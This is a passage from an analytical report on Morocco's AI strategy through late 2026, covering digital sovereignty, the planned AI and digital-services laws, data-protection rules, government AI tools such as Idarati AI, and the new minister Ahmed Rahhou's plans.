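| Cloud | Sites, electricity and the law that applies to stored data | Servers, and probably much of the software |
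| Base models | A planned model in darija and Amazigh | Mistral's expertise and models |
| Data | Public records, prepared by the Data Factory | Little, if the data stay in Morocco |
| Applications | Public services such as Idarati AI | Possibly the models they run on |

Morocco has the most control over data, where the state can act through law. A decree of 22 October 2024, the day before Mezzour left office, regulates how organisations of vital importance use cloud providers. Seghrouchni cited the decree when she called a Moroccan sovereign cloud a strategic priority, according to APAnews. She was speaking at the launch of an AI product by Orange Morocco, part of a French group, which suggests that she did not take sovereignty to mean keeping foreign companies out.

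Chips are the weakest layer. A data centre in Dakhla can keep Moroccan records under Moroccan law, but it will need imported processors and, after some years, replacements. If a foreign government restricted sales, the existing machines would keep running, but Morocco could not easily add to them or replace them. The plan for one gigawatt of capacity would therefore bring more computing into the country but also increase its dependence on imported chips.

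The government responds that it wants to avoid excessive dependence on foreign technology, not all use of it. At the January forum, Seghrouchni warned against "excessive technological dependence", in the words of MWN Lifestyle. The outlet presented the Mistral laboratory as a way to build Moroccan expertise rather than hand over critical work. Seghrouchni told Challenge that the ministry had chosen open-source software and open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. She argued that this lets the state run a model on its own machines, prevents a supplier from locking it in, and guarantees that it can audit the system.

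The first two points are strong, since a company cannot switch off a model that the ministry has already copied. The claim about auditing goes too far, because weights alone do not show what data a company used to train a model. Mistral could also stop publishing the weights of new models, and Morocco would then need its own researchers and computers to keep up.

The plan does more to control data and protect infrastructure than to produce technology, the third aim in the definition Seghrouchni gave in November 2025. The darija and Amazigh model will be the best test of that aim, especially if Moroccan researchers do most of the training.

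### A role in Africa

The roadmap also gives Morocco a regional role, mainly through the Digital for Sustainable Development Hub, which the ministry and UNDP launched in September 2025 to serve Africa and the Arab world. Seghrouchni said the hub would help countries design digital strategies, share their experience, including failures, and develop local solutions. In April 2026 the hub was still being organised and was starting its first uses.

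The roadmap also includes joint technology projects with other countries in the Global South and a plan to host a world AI summit. The Al Jazari institutes are also meant to strengthen institutions in partner countries, according to The North Africa Post. In Fez, Seghrouchni described Morocco as a possible "third voice" on AI governance, distinct from the American, European and Chinese approaches.

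The language models may be harder to export. Darija and Amazigh have speakers in neighbouring countries and among emigrants, but few in most of sub-Saharan Africa. Methods for building a model from scarce data would probably be more useful there than the model itself.

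## Law, oversight and public services up to December 2026

In early December 2026 Morocco still had no law on AI. The draft that the ministry described at the July 2025 conference had apparently grown into a wider bill on digital services, which was not yet law. The government was preparing a separate law on the use of AI.

### The digital services bill

Seghrouchni presented the wider bill, called Digital X.0, in October 2025. It would regulate how public institutions exchange data and add AI to their services, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco prepares new legislation to accelerate digital transformation*. It would also create digital identities for separate sectors, with users controlling their own data. CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* adds that the bill's ethical and accountability principles would cover algorithms in private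 companies as well as public bodies. The bill could therefore apply to the banks and employers that the conference draft left out.

The bill moved slowly. *Morocco Drafts Landmark Law to Govern AI, Data, and Digital Identity* (Njoya, 2025) reported that in early November 2025 the bill was with the General Secretariat of the Government, which checks the legal drafting of bills. In July 2026, according to Le360's *Souveraineté numérique*, Seghrouchni admitted that it was struggling to get through because it "bothers a lot of people", and said she was fighting for it. The article does not identify the opponents. They could plausibly include ministries that would have to share their data and companies that would face new duties, but that is a guess.

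Officials have used several names for what is probably one bill. Seghrouchni called it a digital administration bill in a written answer to a member of parliament, which Ahdath.info published in June 2026. Morocco World News reported her plan for "a new law on digital services". On 7 December her successor, Ahmed Rahhou, told the House of Representatives that the government would finish adopting bill 12.24 on digital services, according to the news site Hespress. Like Digital X.0, that bill covers data exchange, digital identity, AI and data security.

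Moroccan bills carry a year in their numbers, so Bill 12.24 probably dates from 2024, before the conference and perhaps while Mezzour was still minister. If so, the conference did not start this legislation, although it may have added to it.

### The planned AI law

Rahhou told a parliamentary committee on 10 November that work on a legal framework for AI had begun. He called a ban on AI tools the most dangerous option, because people would go on using them without any guidance. A week later he gave Hespress an outline of the law, which would sort uses of AI into three groups:

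- **Prohibited uses**, such as exploiting a person's voice or image without consent.
- **Controlled uses**, which would need a licence, a declaration or monitoring.
- **Free uses**, which would need no permission.

In December he added that health, education and justice would need stricter rules. He named the European Union's AI Act as a particular influence, along with the experience of the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. He also said Morocco would probably not adopt social scoring, in which a state rates citizens on their behaviour and penalises those with low scores.

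Rahhou said the law would impose no specific obligations on the global companies that supply AI, because they only provide a service. He argued that other places with AI laws, including EU countries, had taken the same approach. That is wrong about the EU, whose AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems as well as on the organisations that use them. A better argument for his approach would be that Morocco has a much smaller market than the EU and less power to make foreign companies comply. Under his approach, a Moroccan whose face appears in a fake video could take legal action against the person who made it, but might have no claim against the company whose tool produced it.

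The law may still deal with part of the liability gap that UNESCO identified in 2024, since Rahhou promised to clarify the responsibilities of everyone involved. In Geneva in July 2026, Seghrouchni had called liability for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, "probably one of the greatest legal challenges of this decade", according to the government portal Maroc.ma.

In mid-November Rahhou said the law was still being considered and discussed. A digital law and an AI framework were due in 2025–2026 under the roadmap, so the government will almost certainly miss that date for the AI law and probably for the digital services bill too.

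### Other bills

An update to law 09-08, the data protection law, has progressed further. *Morocco wants to update its data privacy laws for the AI era* (El Khyat, 2026) reported that the CNDP and the justice ministry had prepared amendments to adapt the law to AI, blockchain and precision medicine, and that these had reached the General Secretariat by late November. The government had not published the full text or confirmed a timetable.

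In July 2026 the cabinet adopted bill 52.26 on digital health, which would create a shared medical record, a single health identifier for each patient, a national platform and an agency to run the system. The bill would also regulate access to the data and set penalties, according to Mountassir (2026) in *Santé numérique*. Parliament must still vote on it before it becomes law.

A proposal in June 2026 also sought to create a national AI agency by law. Chaker (2026) covered it in *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l'IA*, an interview with Hanae Belkheir. An agency outside the ministry would have a practical advantage, because one department currently promotes AI, develops AI tools and drafts the rules for them, which gives it a reason to keep those rules light. Seghrouchni's preferred reform, a general directorate for AI, would stay inside the ministry. In June 2026 the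 ministry was still working to create the directorate, more than a year after she had told parliament about it.

### What binds a public body now

The main legal limit on public bodies that use AI is law 09-08, which dates from 2009. It applies whenever a system processes information about identifiable people. A public body must have a defined purpose, collect no more data than it needs, keep the data secure and let people see and correct what it holds about them. Processing sensitive data, such as health records, generally requires authorisation by law or from the CNDP.

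Two of its provisions anticipate the promises of July 2025. The first lets people ask for the logic behind the automated processing of their data. The second bars a body from making a decision with legal effects on a person based solely on automated processing that profiles them. This rule has a weakness, because an official who approves every recommendation without reading it can claim to have made the decision.

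The CNDP can investigate, demand access to data, order a body to correct or erase it, and ban its processing temporarily or permanently. These powers concern personal data rather than AI as such. The CNDP has no authority over a system that manages reservoirs without using personal data, for example, and law 09-08 excludes data that the state collects for national defence or security. The law also does not require a public body to test an AI system for bias before using it, or to publish a list of the systems it runs.

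Some general rules partly fill the gap. Law 03-01 requires the administration to give reasons for certain unfavourable decisions, whether or not it used a computer to reach them. The cloud decree of October 2024 restricts where organisations of vital importance may keep sensitive data. The UNESCO recommendation that Mezzour promised to apply is not binding, and neither are the practical guides on AI that Rahhou's ministry is now preparing for officials.

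### AI systems in the administration

Most of the ministry's AI tools were still in development at the end of 2026. The table combines Rahhou's statements to parliament in November and December, as Alyaoum24 and Hespress reported them, with the projects officials had described earlier.

| System | What it does or would do | Who runs it | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idarati AI | Helps people with administrative procedures | Digital ministry | Among the first concrete projects, September 2026 |
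| Absence recording | Reads photographed lists of absent pupils | Education ministry | Piloted, July 2025 |
| Legal assistant | Searches legal texts and helps officials draft bills and decrees | Digital ministry | In development |
| Business assistant | Guides companies through procedures, obligations and support schemes | Digital ministry | In development |
| Shared AI platform | Gives agencies AI tools on national infrastructure | Digital ministry | In development |
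| Procedure agent | Follows an application from submission to result | Digital ministry | Planned |
| Voice service | Offers a simple spoken version of services by phone or computer | Digital ministry | Planned |
| Drafting tools | Help officials write documents and do a first reading of files | Digital ministry | Planned |

The published accounts include no user numbers or evaluations for any of these systems. This matters most for Idarati AI, which the public uses directly, because a person who follows its wrong advice may miss a deadline or bring the wrong papers. User numbers would not reveal such errors, so the ministry would have to compare a sample of Idarati AI's answers with the official procedures and publish the error rate.

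The drafting tools carry a different risk. An official who receives an AI summary of a file may never read the file itself, so the summary can influence a decision that the official formally makes. The procedure agent would go further by connecting to administrative systems and exchanging data with them.

The shared platform is meant to let agencies use advanced AI models without handing over personal information such as names or identity numbers. It would hide sensitive details on a local machine, send the remaining text to a model, and restore the details when the answer comes back. This protection is incomplete because the remaining text can still identify someone, for example if it mentions an unusual illness and a small village.

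On 16 November, Rahhou said the ministry would run trials in processing files, analysing data, preparing reports and supporting decisions. It would measure their effect on productivity, service quality and processing times before expanding the successful ones. These measures are sensible, but an agency could become faster and more productive while wrongly refusing more applications. The trials would also need to count errors, successful appeals and differences between groups of applicants.

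The ministry has also sought ideas from outside the administration. Its 2026 RamadanIA hackathon, held in all 12 regions to develop AI with local benefits, drew 4,000 applications and 358 participants, according to Ahdath.info. The ministry later supported 13 of the 94 teams.

### The new ministry

The change of minister followed the parliamentary election of 23 September 2026. The PAM came first with 97 of the 395 seats, and its leader, Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, became the first woman to head a Moroccan government. Moutawakil (2026) reported in *SM le Roi Mohammed VI préside la cérémonie de nomination* that the king appointed Ahmed Rahhou minister of artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform on 16 October. Ryad Mezzour remained industry minister. Ghita Mezzour was not in the new government.

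Rahhou, a former president of the Competition Council, is one of the few cabinet members without an open party affiliation, according to Le360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée*. Unlike Mezzour and Seghrouchni, he is a full minister, with his own minister delegate for administrative reform, Aïcha Guellaa. His higher rank may help him negotiate with other departments. At the handover on 19 October, he promised to work with them on digital sovereignty, cybersecurity and data protection.

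At the same ceremony, Seghrouchni listed the achievements of the sector she had overseen. According to Hespress, her list included the national conference, the AI roadmap and Digital Morocco 2030, which dates from Mezzour's time in office.

### Rahhou's plans

Rahhou presented his ministry's 2027 budget to parliament on 10 November and answered questions about AI six days later. Most of his plans continue his predecessors' work:

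| Plan in November 2026 | What it continues | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source Moroccan language model in 2027 | The model in darija and Amazigh in Morocco AI 2030 | The release date |
| Work on about 2,800 administrative procedures | Law 55.19 and the Idarati portal | AI analysis of the legal texts behind them |
| 2.5 billion dirhams for startups | The venture capital scheme of April 2026 | Apparently nothing in the amount |
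| Four Jazari institutes | The network that Seghrouchni launched | Their general assemblies have met |
| Retraining for jobs that AI will change | Existing training programmes | A plan to identify the most affected occupations |

The ministry has listed and linked 2,800 procedures, but this does not mean that AI handles 2,800 services. The ministry has also analysed about 10,000 legal texts to find requirements missing from the list. This preparation is useful because an AI assistant working from an incomplete list will give incomplete advice. In December Rahhou said he wanted to make the Idarati portal binding on public bodies, with each one responsible for keeping its entries in line with the law. This change may improve the service more than a better AI model would.

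The ministry has also processed the official gazette from 1913 to 2026, about 400,000 pages, and organised some 90,000 legal texts from the Adala database. For the language model, Rahhou listed about 300 million units of text, 150 gigabytes of documents and 10,000 hours of recorded darija. Hespress describes the text collection as complete, while Alyaoum24 describes it as still in progress.

If the 300 million "units" are tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes, the collection is very small, since developers train large general-purpose models on trillions. The ministry could use such a collection to adapt an existing model to Moroccan law and language, but could not build a strong general model from it alone, so the 2027 release will probably be built on a base model from elsewhere. The darija recordings may be the more distinctive asset, and the ministry is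 also developing a speech-recognition model with Mistral AI.

The 2.5 billion dirhams matches the fund managers' target from April, so Rahhou was most likely describing the same money. According to Alyaoum24's *الحكومة تكشف عن خطة بـ2.5 مليار درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمغرب*, he also wanted to encourage Moroccan companies to adopt AI. His more original idea was to give startups and private companies better access to public contracts, because he thought their share was too small. This would give startups customers as well as money, but it would also make it more urgent to write rules on public purchases of AI, which UNESCO noted in 2024 were missing.

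Continuity was partly deliberate, as Rahhou named "AI Made in Morocco" and Digital Morocco 2030 as the basis of his work. Guellaa likewise said AI technician training had begun under the previous government, according to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement mise sur la formation, les infrastructures et la souveraineté numérique* (2026). But the king had called for a new generation of strategies on AI and the digital economy when he opened the parliamentary year, so the government may still revise the roadmap.

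### Human rights warnings and other criticism

On 14 October 2026, two days before the new government took office, Amina Bouayach, the president of the National Human Rights Council, warned a conference in Athens that disinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and biased algorithms could threaten privacy, weaken access to reliable information and reinforce discrimination. She also criticised the misuse of facial recognition, according to *Amina Bouayach Warns of AI Risks to Human Rights at Athens Conference* (Zouiten, 2026).

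Bouayach was speaking about AI in general and did not accuse a particular Moroccan agency. Her most demanding request was for safeguards during a system's design, development and testing, not only after it had caused harm. For Morocco's administration, that would mean checking the legal assistant and the procedure agent while the ministry is still developing them.

Rahhou's later statements address some of these concerns, although he was not replying to her. His plan to prohibit the use of a person's voice or image without consent would cover many deepfakes. Stricter rules for health, education and justice could reduce discrimination where it does the most damage. He was less definite about surveillance, citing Europe's limits on tracking people as an example to consider but not promising to restrict facial recognition in Morocco.

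Other critics focused on the slow pace of legislation. Benyahia (2026) reported in *IA et démocratie* that an engineers' forum had called for a national ethical framework in August 2026. In *Le Maroc de la citoyenneté numérique a besoin d'une nouvelle génération*, Jraifi asked whether the law was keeping up with the technology and argued for new legislation. Hespress reported that a North African forum on internet governance, meeting in Rabat in November, also recommended updating digital laws.

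The government does not dispute that rules are necessary. In its 2027 finance bill, it acknowledges the digital divide, cyber threats, dependence on foreign technology, and AI's use of energy and water, according to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle et souveraineté numérique* (2026). Rahhou defends the timing by saying that Morocco needs a framework that suits its own circumstances and protects citizens' data without restricting their freedom. That is a fair reason to consult widely on the AI law, but a weaker defence of the delay to the digital services bill, which had already reached the government's legal office a year earlier.
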